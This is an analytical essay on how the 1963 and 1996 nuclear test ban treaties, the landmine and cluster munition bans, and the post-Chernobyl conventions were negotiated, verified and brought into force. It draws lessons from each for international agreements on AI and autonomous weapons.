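The 1996 treaty is much longer than the 1963 treaty and, unlike it, provides for inspections, yet the Conference on Disarmament negotiated it in little more than half the time that three governments had needed for the earlier one. This was partly because seismologists from Sweden and other middle powers had already spent almost two decades designing and testing a monitoring system. However, the 1996 treaty is still not in force after thirty years, although the 1963 treaty took effect eleven weeks after the negotiators agreed on it.

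### The argument over detection

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radioactive fallout. On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" under which the nuclear powers would stop testing while they discussed disarmament. The next year the Soviet Union proposed a test ban as part of a disarmament plan that also required the United States to close its foreign bases. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, regard the superpowers' proposals of those years as mainly propaganda. Other governments kept pressing the superpowers through the UN General Assembly, which passed a dozen resolutions on testing before 1963, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

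Serious work began in the summer of 1958, when scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to consider whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors. Their report led the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom to stop testing and open treaty talks that October.

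The scientific agreement lasted less than five months. Burr and Montford (2003) use declassified American documents to describe its collapse in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. In January 1959 US officials announced that new data made small underground explosions much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet delegation refused to reopen the question and correctly disputed the figures. The US Air Force office that analysed the data had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Some Air Force scientists also had doubts, but the work was so secret that a review didn't find the mistake until several years later.

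The number of earthquakes mattered because inspectors could visit only a sample of the unexplained tremors. American officials based their usual demand, 20 inspections a year, on visiting a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events. Suppose inspectors choose k of N events at random, m of the events are secret tests, and a visit always reveals a test. The chance of catching the cheating state is then about

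1 − (1 − k/N)^m

With 100 unexplained earthquakes and five secret tests, 20 inspections would succeed about 67% of the time and three inspections about 14%. Intelligence about where to look would raise both figures. Doubling the number of unexplained earthquakes has the same effect as halving the number of inspections, so the Air Force's error made the American demand look more necessary than it was.

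By early 1963 the two sides were close on the number of inspections. The United States was asking for eight to ten, though President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three. His offer came partly from a misunderstanding, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of the records. After two informal conversations held without an interpreter, Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator would accept two to four, but he insisted that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev probably objected to any inspections, because he later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

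In April 1962, the eight non-aligned members of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva offered a compromise memorandum. They suggested building on existing national seismic stations and creating an international commission of scientists, which a state could invite to visit the site of a suspicious event. They told the committee that they were offering new ideas rather than a complete plan. The American delegation reported in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* that for four weeks it had addressed almost all its statements on testing to the memorandum. The delegation was careful to concede nothing, and although the memorandum changed what the nuclear powers discussed, it did not change their positions.

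### Ten days in Moscow

The United States and Britain had proposed a ban that exempted underground tests several times since 1959. Such a ban needed no inspectors, because other states could detect explosions above ground from outside Soviet territory. Khrushchev had always refused and demanded a complete ban. He changed his mind on 2 July 1963, and the three governments met in Moscow on 15 July.

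Khrushchev began by withdrawing his offer of two or three inspections, which ended any prospect of a complete ban. The Soviet side then accepted most of a draft that the Americans and British had published in August 1962, but objected to two clauses. One allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, and the other let a party withdraw if someone else's test threatened its security. On 17 July the Americans gave up the clause on peaceful explosions in exchange for the right to withdraw. The Soviet foreign minister also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances but agreed not to make the treaty depend on it. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July.

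The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement, but talks in early 1963 broke down over inspections, as earlier ones had. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed that obstacle. Khrushchev also had a motive unrelated to Cuba. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, reported in a cable quoted in the US State Department's *Editorial Note* that Khrushchev hoped to isolate China, his rival for leadership of the communist world, as the one country refusing to cooperate. China and France both opposed the treaty, but they were not part of the Moscow talks and so could not obstruct them.

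Michael Wright, a British delegate to the earlier talks, gave more credit to preparation. He argued, in an essay published alongside Delcoigne's *The Test Ban Treaty* on the treaty's tenth anniversary, that the crisis led to a treaty because years of tedious negotiation had narrowed the differences. He also complained that politicians had to base lasting policies on scientific advice that kept changing. Both points seem right. The final bargaining was quick because the negotiators already had a draft and knew which clauses mattered to the other side.

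Reaching agreement quickly had drawbacks. To get the treaty through the Senate, Kennedy needed the support of his military leaders, which he won by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but Kimball and Boese argue that it also weakened public pressure for a complete ban, because the most visible part of the arms race had disappeared. About three quarters of the more than 2,000 known nuclear tests took place after the treaty.

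An AI agreement could be negotiated quickly for the same reason if it covered only what outsiders can easily observe, such as the public release of new models. Developers could then continue their most advanced work in private, as weapons designers continued testing underground.

### The failed talks of 1977 to 1980

The same three governments tried again for a complete ban in October 1977. Within months the Soviet Union had accepted a pause in peaceful nuclear explosions, inspections by invitation, and ten tamper-resistant seismic stations on its territory. These concessions went well beyond its position in July 1963.

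The talks then slowed. American weapons laboratories and military leaders argued that they needed tests to keep existing warheads reliable, and President Carter cut the proposed length of the treaty to three years. He also gave priority to a separate treaty limiting missiles. Britain rejected a Soviet demand that it also host ten stations. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, little chance of agreement remained, and the talks ended in November 1980. Carter's successor, Ronald Reagan, declined to resume them.

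The episode suggests that having few parties is not enough to make negotiations fast. The three parties had narrowed their technical differences much further than in 1963, but this time the US government was divided over whether it wanted the treaty, and no crisis forced a decision.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Sweden had been working on the detection problem since the 1960s. In 1966 it invited scientists from Japan, India, Australia, Canada and possibly Italy to pool their methods of detecting underground tests, NZPA-Reuter's *Swedish Disarmament Bid* reported at the time. In July 1973 it also submitted working papers to the last of a series of expert meetings in Geneva, which Console, in *The GSE Story*, counts among the forerunners of the later monitoring system.

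On 22 July 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts, made up mostly of seismologists. The committee asked the group to specify the characteristics of an international system for detecting seismic events, but not to judge whether that system would be good enough to verify a treaty. This kept the most divisive question out of the meetings, so scientists from both blocs could continue working together through the worst years of the Cold War. Sweden pursued the political side separately, and around the time of the group's first sessions it told the committee that it would soon submit a draft treaty.

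In the group's original design, each station would routinely send abroad the arrival times and strengths of the waves from a tremor, and supply the full recording only on request. International data centres would combine the measurements from many stations to locate each event, and governments would decide for themselves whether it was a nuclear test. One of their main clues is the strength of the waves that travel along the earth's surface. An underground explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces weak surface waves for its size, while an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, usually produces stronger ones.

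The group tested its ideas in three large technical trials. In late 1984, stations in 37 countries exchanged measurements over the telecommunications network that weather services use. In the spring of 1991, 34 countries sent full recordings to data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Much of this work still depended on analysts who could not keep up with the volume of data, and having four centres produce overlapping results proved cumbersome.

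The group therefore changed the design for the third test. A single centre near Washington automatically received continuous data from the main stations and requested recordings from a second set of stations when needed. *GSETT 3* (1994), a paper written during the planning, called the test an "unprecedented global effort". Svein Mykkeltveit, a Norwegian seismologist, led the planning, according to NORSAR, Norway's seismic research foundation. Full operation began in January 1995, a year after the treaty negotiations opened.

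Digital instruments, satellite links and cheap computers had made much of the 1970s design obsolete by then. This did little harm because the design was not yet part of any treaty, so the experts could replace it after each test without asking a parliament to ratify the change.

The group held its 32nd session in August 1991 under Ola Dahlman of Sweden (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). By then it had been meeting about twice a year for 15 years. The CTBT negotiating mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, directed negotiators to take the group's work into account. The treaty's seismic network has the same two-tier structure as the group's third test, with 50 primary stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request. *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), a NORSAR paper, drew lessons from the test while diplomats were still negotiating. The delegates could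 therefore work from a running system and give more attention to the other monitoring technologies. In 1958, by contrast, scientists had produced a plan in two months, and a single set of mistaken data undermined it.

The group could not settle how much risk a government should accept or when inspectors should enter its territory. China wanted inspections to be hard to launch, and the United States wanted them to be easier. The negotiators eventually agreed to require 30 votes in a 51-member council to approve an inspection, a number they chose as a compromise and not on the basis of seismology.

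Middle powers could sponsor similar work on AI before they have a negotiating mandate, for example on tests for dangerous capabilities or methods of tracking specialised chips. Unlike the seismologists, AI experts would have to revise their tests for almost every generation of models, so the most lasting result might be an international group of experts used to revising them together.

### How the 1996 text got past India

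Russia, Britain, the United States and France had all stopped testing by 1992. In late 1993 the General Assembly unanimously asked the Conference on Disarmament to negotiate a complete ban, and talks opened in January 1994. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, dates serious progress from May 1995, when NPT members extended that treaty indefinitely. They also set a goal of finishing the test ban by 1996.

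France and China strained the talks by announcing that they needed more tests first. But in August 1995 France said it would accept a ban with no exception for small explosions, and the United States did the same a day later. China held out for an exception for peaceful explosions until June 1996 and carried out its last test that July.

By early 1996 the delegates' working draft contained more than a thousand pairs of brackets, which mark disputed wording. In February Australia presented a complete treaty text without brackets to show that agreement was possible. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador chairing the talks, proposed his own text in May, with a compromise on each open dispute. He revised it in June and then resisted most further changes, since any concession to one government could lose him another's support.

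India had called for an end to testing since Nehru was prime minister, but it now wanted to keep its own option to build nuclear weapons. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament. It also objected that they could keep improving their weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, for which their long testing records gave them an advantage. On 20 June 1996 India announced that it would not sign the treaty.

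Britain, Russia and China insisted that the treaty should not take effect without India, Pakistan and Israel, which had stayed outside the NPT. Ramaker's revised text therefore included India among the states that had to ratify. India saw this as an attempt to coerce it. In August it used the consensus rule to stop the Conference from adopting the text, and then from sending the text to the General Assembly.

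Australia got around the veto by submitting the same text as a draft resolution to the Assembly, which decides by vote. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against, and Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained.

The move took only about three weeks because Australia had a finished text that all five acknowledged nuclear powers supported. The states that later left a consensus forum to write a separate treaty on landmines had no such text. A middle power that knew the procedure well could rescue an AI agreement in the same way, provided the leading AI states already wanted it.

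### The 44 states

The General Assembly could adopt the text over India's objection, but India could still block the treaty from taking effect. The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will, these are the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time.

The rule had a reasonable purpose, since governments did not want to give up testing while a potential rival could still test. But even if each of the 44 states were 95% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all would do so would be only about 10% (0.95^44). In reality the decisions are linked, which makes the odds harder to calculate but gives several of the hold-outs a reason to wait for one another. Pakistan, for example, is unlikely to ratify before India does.

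The 1996 treaty would have come into force quickly if it had required ratification by only 40 states, whichever they were. Norway and Ireland brought the number of ratifications past 40 in July 1999, less than three years after the treaty opened for signature, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the body in Vienna that is preparing for the treaty to take effect. Under the NPT's rule, which also required ratification by the United States, the treaty would still not be in force, because the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999 and the United States has not ratified it since.

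Of the 44 states, 26 had ratified by the end of 1999, and Indonesia became the 36th in 2012. Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021) listed eight states whose ratification was missing. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 to match the American position, which raised the number missing to nine.

| Position in 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but not ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia, United States |
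| Not signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

States outside this list are still ratifying. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but this brought entry into force no closer. Sweden and the Philippines led a conference in 2025 to encourage the missing states to ratify, though such conferences cannot waive the rule.

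### Monitoring without a treaty in force

The states that signed the treaty set up a preparatory commission in November 1996 and have been building and paying for the treaty's monitoring system since. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations detect waves from explosions underground, under water and in the air, and radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases that could confirm that an explosion was nuclear. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of the planned 321 stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories. China, Russia and the United States all host stations, including a Chinese infrasound station certified in 2025, although none of the three is a party to the treaty.

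The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which analyses them and passes the results to every signatory. A country without a large seismic network can therefore check a nuclear power's claims. The CTBTO can also update its methods without amending the treaty. In 2025 its expert working group approved a machine-learning program as the new starting point for the analysts who review events.

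Money is a growing problem for the CTBTO. Its budget was about $139 million in 2025 and will be the same in 2026, with no allowance for inflation. It collected about 84% of members' contributions in 2025, down from around 95% of the dollar share and 93% of the euro share a year earlier. Much of its equipment was also reaching the end of its working life. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) also reports concern that lack of funds threatens the monitoring.

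The system can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to a CTBTO (2026) statement. Smaller explosions are harder to identify. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020. China denied it and said Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own testing. The CTBTO said its stations had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart at that time, but that it could not determine their cause from the data.

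*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) explains why the data do little to settle the accusation. American officials alleged that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In hard rock like that at China's test site, this could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-tonne test might resemble one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. NORSAR independently found a signal from the area with some features of an explosion, but it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation because it had good data from only one station and an earthquake could have produced the same pattern.

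The dispute matters more because both of the largest nuclear powers threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). On 30 September 2026, the United States also set off conventional explosives underground in an experiment to improve detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

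The treaty provides for on-site inspections to investigate ambiguous signals, but no state can request one until the treaty is in force. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection in Namibia (Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). It was the CTBTO's first full field exercise since 2014.

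## The landmine and cluster munition bans

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions places the same ban on bombs, rockets and shells that scatter smaller bomblets, many of which fail to explode on landing and kill civilians for years afterwards. Canada started the first negotiation and Norway the second, without waiting for the United States, Russia or China. States signed the Mine Ban Treaty fourteen months after Canada proposed it, less than half the time the Conference on Disarmament had just spent on the nuclear test ban.

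### Two treaties outside the consensus forum

Both efforts began after talks failed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 the members settled for modest new limits on mines instead of a ban. That October Canada hosted 50 sympathetic states in Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts.

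Austria was circulating a draft through its embassies by November, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*, an official history. In December the General Assembly voted 155 to 0, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution urging states to pursue a binding ban. Experts discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997, and Germany hosted a meeting on verification in April. In June, 97 states signed a declaration in Brussels accepting the Austrian text as a basis for negotiation. The formal talks in Oslo took less than three weeks.

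A decade later, CCW members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions. On the last day of their November 2006 conference, Norway announced that it would start its own talks, which became known as the Oslo process. The UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012) traces the process through conferences in Oslo, Lima, Vienna, Wellington and Dublin. The Acronym Institute notes that the 46 states that committed themselves in Oslo included users or producers of the weapon such as France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

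| Step | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| First conference | 3–5 October 1996 | 22–23 February 2007 |
| Draft in circulation | November 1996 | May 2007 |
| States accept the draft as a basis | June 1997 (97 states) | February 2008 (82 states) |
| Text adopted | 18 September 1997 | 30 May 2008 |
| Signing conference | 3–4 December 1997 (122 states) | 3–4 December 2008 (94 states) |
| Ratifications needed | Any 40 | Any 30 |
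| Entry into force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 |

The mine treaty entered into force fifteen months after signature, while the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 took less than nine. Canada's Library of Parliament, which Global Rift quotes, is therefore wrong to call the mine treaty's entry into force the fastest ever for a multilateral arms agreement. The drafting, however, was remarkably fast given how many governments were involved.

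The fourteen-month figure also leaves out earlier work. Many of the same officials and campaigners had argued about mines in the CCW talks of 1995 and 1996, and governments had tried since the early 2000s to negotiate a CCW protocol on cluster munitions. The short timetables show how fast willing states can negotiate a treaty once they stop waiting for the others.

### How the procedure saved time

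Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, credits these talks' common purpose, voting, deadlines and wide participation. The small core groups of governments that ran the talks and wrote the drafts mattered at least as much for speed.

The cluster munition talks avoided a fight over the negotiating mandate because states had to accept the goal before joining. Only states that had endorsed the Wellington declaration could negotiate in Dublin, and the rest could only observe. The declaration committed endorsing states to a binding ban on cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians, so they could not delay the talks by arguing that voluntary guidelines were enough. The Ottawa process on landmines let governments choose whether to participate or observe.

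The core groups then saved negotiators from having to merge rival drafts, which had delayed the NPT. Austria produced three complete versions of the mine treaty in about six months. At Wellington, the core group left its cluster munitions text unchanged and put proposed amendments in a separate compendium. Delegates therefore arrived in Dublin with a clean text and a list of changes to accept or reject, whereas the test ban negotiators had worked from a heavily bracketed draft.

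Deadlines prevented open-ended postponement, although they were less firm than they appeared. Arms Control Today reported in 2007 that Sweden called the end-2008 target an "ambition" and that Canada, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands said much the same, but they still met it. Setting a date for a signing ceremony probably helps even if the date isn't binding, because ministers have to decide by then whether to attend.

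The option to vote meant that no single state could veto a decision. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) gives the best account of how this worked in the Oslo negotiation on mines. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, but the chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, never called a vote. He only had to judge where most delegations stood. With all 90 full participants voting, an exception to the ban would have needed 60 votes. African states made up about a third of the conference and wanted an immediate ban without exceptions, which was enough to defeat any proposed exception.

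The effect of campaign groups on speed is harder to isolate. At least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) put a campaigner on their delegations, and some of these campaigners negotiated the article on aid to mine victims, which the early drafts lacked. Campaigners also opposed compromises that might have satisfied the United States, and this did not shorten the talks. They probably affected timing more by building domestic support for the ban. Human Rights Watch (2011) describes a series of meetings between May 1996 and December 1997, many of them meant to build political will while diplomats worked on the text. Governments that had already secured domestic support had less to settle before ratifying.

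The treaties also saved time by leaving out strict verification and ratification requirements. In the mine talks, Germany wanted something close to real verification and Mexico initially wanted none. They settled on annual reports by each state about itself, with a fact-finding mission if a majority of members authorises one. Leaving out routine inspections saved a lot of time, given how long inspections had held up a test ban, but it makes cheating easier. The mine treaty could enter into force once any 40 states ratified it, so no single government could block it as India and others have blocked the test ban. Article 18 also let a state declare, when it ratified, that it would apply the core prohibition at once.

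### The price of leaving out the great powers

The United States had sponsored the 1996 resolution calling for a ban, and in August 1997 it unexpectedly joined the Oslo talks. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea, retain a munition that mixes anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, and be able to leave the treaty if attacked. Canada's prime minister called President Clinton to discuss narrowing these demands to a long delay before the ban applied. Campaigners and the strictest governments denounced the idea, and the American delegation withdrew on the last working day rather than lose a vote.

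Some governments, including Australia, Germany and Spain, were willing to make some concessions to the United States. Others replied that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban, so weakening the text for the United States would bring in at most one great power. Russia, China and India did not negotiate, though some attended as observers. A senior diplomat told Velin that the treaty's loose verification and definitions had kept all three away.

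The coalition also worked to keep mines out of the slower Conference on Disarmament. Sources close to Canada told Velin that Ottawa did not want the Conference to take up mines until the treaty was finished. The Conference failed to agree to do so in the spring and summer of 1997, which suggests that middle powers can also benefit from deadlock.

The United States, Russia and China have not signed the cluster munitions convention either, and both Russia and Ukraine have openly used these weapons in their war.

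### Whether the ban restrains states that never joined

Supporters of these treaties argue that a ban can make a weapon shameful even for states that have not joined. Adam Bower examines this claim in a book that Birdsall reviews in *Norms Without the Great Powers*. Bower concluded that the great powers could not simply ignore the mine ban, as a theory of pure self-interest would predict, and had to engage with expectations they officially rejected. He also found that some states outside the treaty tried to narrow the ban by promoting legal arrangements that would still permit mines.

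The landmine ban has clearly reduced its members' stockpiles. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from the campaign's research arm, counts 94 states that have finished destroying their stocks, totaling more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine missed their destruction deadlines by many years. States elsewhere still hold millions of mines, according to a UN human rights report described in DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026).

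The United States offers the best evidence that the mine ban treaty influenced countries that did not join it. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the country made no new mines for years, used them in only one isolated incident (in Afghanistan in 2002) and paid more than any other country for mine clearance. It also exported none before 2024. However, the American export moratorium dates from 1992, four years before Axworthy's invitation, so the treaty may have helped to sustain it but did not cause it. But in late 2024 President Biden's administration announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on American use.

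Russia has used mines extensively since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Myanmar's forces have increased their use. The monitor still lists twelve states outside the treaty as producers, though only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. Iran has recently advertised mines for export. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Casualties are a poor test of the norm, however, because improvised mines cause more casualties than any other type, and armed groups make many of those mines.

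The record fits a modest version of the supporters' claim. Some states outside the treaty held back while they had little military need for mines, and the ban made using them more embarrassing. It did not stop Russia from laying mines in Ukraine or the United States from supplying mines to Ukraine. It is impossible to say how many more mines states outside the treaty would have used without it.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

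In March 2025 the ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five countries border Russia, and all cited its invasion of Ukraine. They gave formal notice between June and August, which started a six-month waiting period. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December, and Finland left in early 2026, as did Poland on 20 February. The withdrawals took eleven months from the first recommendation, less time than it had taken to write the treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again.

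No state had left the landmine ban treaty before these five. They were only about 3% of the membership, which now stands at 162 and includes new members such as Lebanon (MAG, *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, 2026). But most of the other members do not expect an invasion, so their staying is little evidence of how they would act if they did. The treaty's monitors say it faces its greatest test (CTV News, *Landmine ban treaty facing 'greatest test'*, 2026). At their December 2025 meeting, the remaining members expressed "regret" over the withdrawals, which New Zealand, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama considered too weak.

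The withdrawal clause may have hastened the exits. A state that is fighting a war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. The negotiators had refused an American request for a right to withdraw when attacked, so a government that fears an attack has reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war, so it was too late to leave this way. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, and the other members replied that the treaty does not permit suspension.

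The five governments left the mine ban treaty because they judged the threat from Russia differently. Technology played almost no part in their decision, and better drafting would not have kept them in. The treaty defines a mine as a device set off by a person's presence or touch, and the negotiators left out the word "primarily", which might have let a manufacturer claim some other main purpose. That definition still covers the newer American mines that disable themselves after a time.

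### What would carry over to AI

Even this pace is slow compared with frontier AI development. With a new leading model every 77 days, each of the two American developers in METR's log would have replaced its best model five times between Axworthy's invitation and the signing in Ottawa, and eleven times before the treaty took effect. Time horizons that kept doubling every four months would grow about elevenfold by the signing and about 150-fold by entry into force. A coalition could therefore avoid several years of delay and still need rules that do not depend on particular models.

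Much of the procedure would transfer easily to AI. Middle powers need nobody's permission to draft a treaty, set a date for signing it, admit only states that share the goal and let them vote. They would find it harder to make promises that affect AI development. Each new member of the mine treaty gave up weapons or the option of acquiring them, and Canada destroyed 92,551 of its own mines in 1997. But companies in two countries build the leading AI models. If thirty other governments banned such models, or joined a coalition against superintelligence, the developers could carry on much as before unless those governments also used their control over something the companies need, such as access to their markets, sites for data centres or chipmaking equipment.

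Campaigners would also find it harder to mobilise shame over frontier AI. They could show the public people who had lost limbs to mines, a weapon of limited military value, but frontier models are commercially valuable and their gravest risks have not yet happened. Weak verification made the mine treaty quick. Armies can hide and smuggle mines, and one diplomat argued in 1997 that nobody could track them effectively anyway. Weak verification would matter more for AI, because a developer that secretly trains a much more capable model might gain a great deal, whereas a state that secretly keeps a few thousand mines gains little over its neighbours.

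The method suits weapons that use AI better than it suits frontier models, because many middle powers buy or build such weapons and could give some up. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, written for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in 2026, Wan, Tefera and colleagues focus on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. They urge concerned states to stop waiting for consensus in the UN talks and start an Oslo-style process. Human Rights Watch made a similar proposal in 2022, when more than 70 states already supported a new treaty, compared with the 46 that began the Oslo process.

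Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups, from the strongest oversight of compliance to the weakest: independent verification, self-reporting by states, consultation only, and no oversight. The last group is the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the degree of trust that had existed between rivals who each had much to fear from undetected cheating.

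These findings do little to support their recommendation of an Oslo-style process. The counts concern oversight, while the argument for the process rests on the single example of cluster munitions. The findings also come from the same two-day research sprint as the Uppsala study of ratification delays. It is not clear that the process would fix the problem they found, because the treaties it is modelled on rely mainly on self-reporting. A similar treaty for autonomous weapons would probably sit in the middle of their scale. They concede that it would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but they expect its standards to spread.

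That expectation is reasonable for states that could manage without the weapon. It is weaker for front-line states such as Poland and Finland, which were willing members of the mine ban until they thought they might have to fight. Negotiators would be asking them to sign a treaty on autonomous weapons while the war in Ukraine is giving them reasons to want such systems. The drafters could at least define the weapon by what it does without a human decision, as the mine treaty defined a mine by how its victim sets it off, so that weapons with newer software would not fall outside the treaty.

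## The Chernobyl conventions and the ozone treaties

The coalition behind the mine ban saved time by going ahead without the great powers, but in the 1980s governments found two ways to move quickly with them. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months, helped by guidelines that officials had already written. The ozone treaties took longer, but their drafters included a procedure for tightening the limits later without waiting for every parliament to approve.

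### Five months from accident to convention

Soviet authorities said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for two days, until monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. Other governments wanted countries to have a duty to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and a way to arrange help when one happened. In early May, Australia proposed an agreement on each. The dates in the table come mostly from the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), which contains the drafts and the record of the drafters' last meeting.

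| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 1986 | Accident |
| 21 May 1986 | IAEA board decides to convene experts to draft the agreements |
| 21 July 1986 | Experts from 62 states start work in Vienna |
| 15 August 1986 | Experts adopt both drafts by consensus |
| 26 September 1986 | Special session of IAEA members adopts both conventions |
| 27 October 1986 | Notification convention enters into force |
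| 26 February 1987 | Assistance convention enters into force |

Under the first convention, a state that has a nuclear accident must immediately notify any state the accident may physically affect, directly or through the IAEA. It must then supply details such as the cause, the amount of radioactive material released and where the material is likely to spread. The second convention sets terms for requesting and offering help, including who directs the foreign teams and who pays, but it doesn't require any state to send help.

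Each convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and a state could consent simply by signing. Three did so on the first day, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), and the convention took effect 30 days later. Argentina's expert disliked this because a government that signed without comment would be bound at once.

The conventions were adopted quickly in large part because they required so little of states. Both superpowers wanted an agreement, and a duty to warn places almost no burden on a state until it has an accident. Neither convention limits how a state builds or runs its reactors, or provides for inspections. Even at that speed, an AI developer that replaced its leading model every 77 days would have done so about twice between the accident and the conventions' adoption.

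### What the earlier guidelines contributed

Officials had worked on nuclear emergencies for more than twenty years before Chernobyl. Watanabe recounts in *Multilateral conventions* that Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed an assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963, and that European neighbours began making bilateral agreements on warning and assistance in 1977. The agency considered a wider assistance agreement in the mid-1960s, but it proved unattainable.

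After a US reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the IAEA's board to have a convention drafted. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) reports that members saw the value of a binding treaty but expected it to take a long time. They therefore chose to write advisory guidelines first, which negotiators might use later. The agency issued guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

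The guidelines on assistance were close to a ready-made treaty. The IAEA recommended them to states negotiating bilateral or regional agreements, and said that a stricken country and those helping it could also adopt them on the spot during an emergency.

The experts of 1986 made uneven use of this work. They started from drafts by the agency's secretariat, which Australia's expert called invaluable. The assistance convention's preamble mentions the agency's guidelines, but the notification convention's does not. Argentina's expert complained that the notification text omitted some of the 1985 recommendations, and wanted technical committees to keep working on which events to report and how neighbours should plan together. The experts had also dropped an article requiring affected countries to share their own measurements of contamination. Austria's expert said turning the guidelines into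 conventions had taken considerable political will, and found the result somewhat disappointing.

The guidelines probably saved weeks of technical work, because the experts did not have to decide from scratch what a warning should contain or how a relief team should operate. But a similar proposal had been before the board for years, and the American expert said governments had not been ready to adopt it until the last few months.

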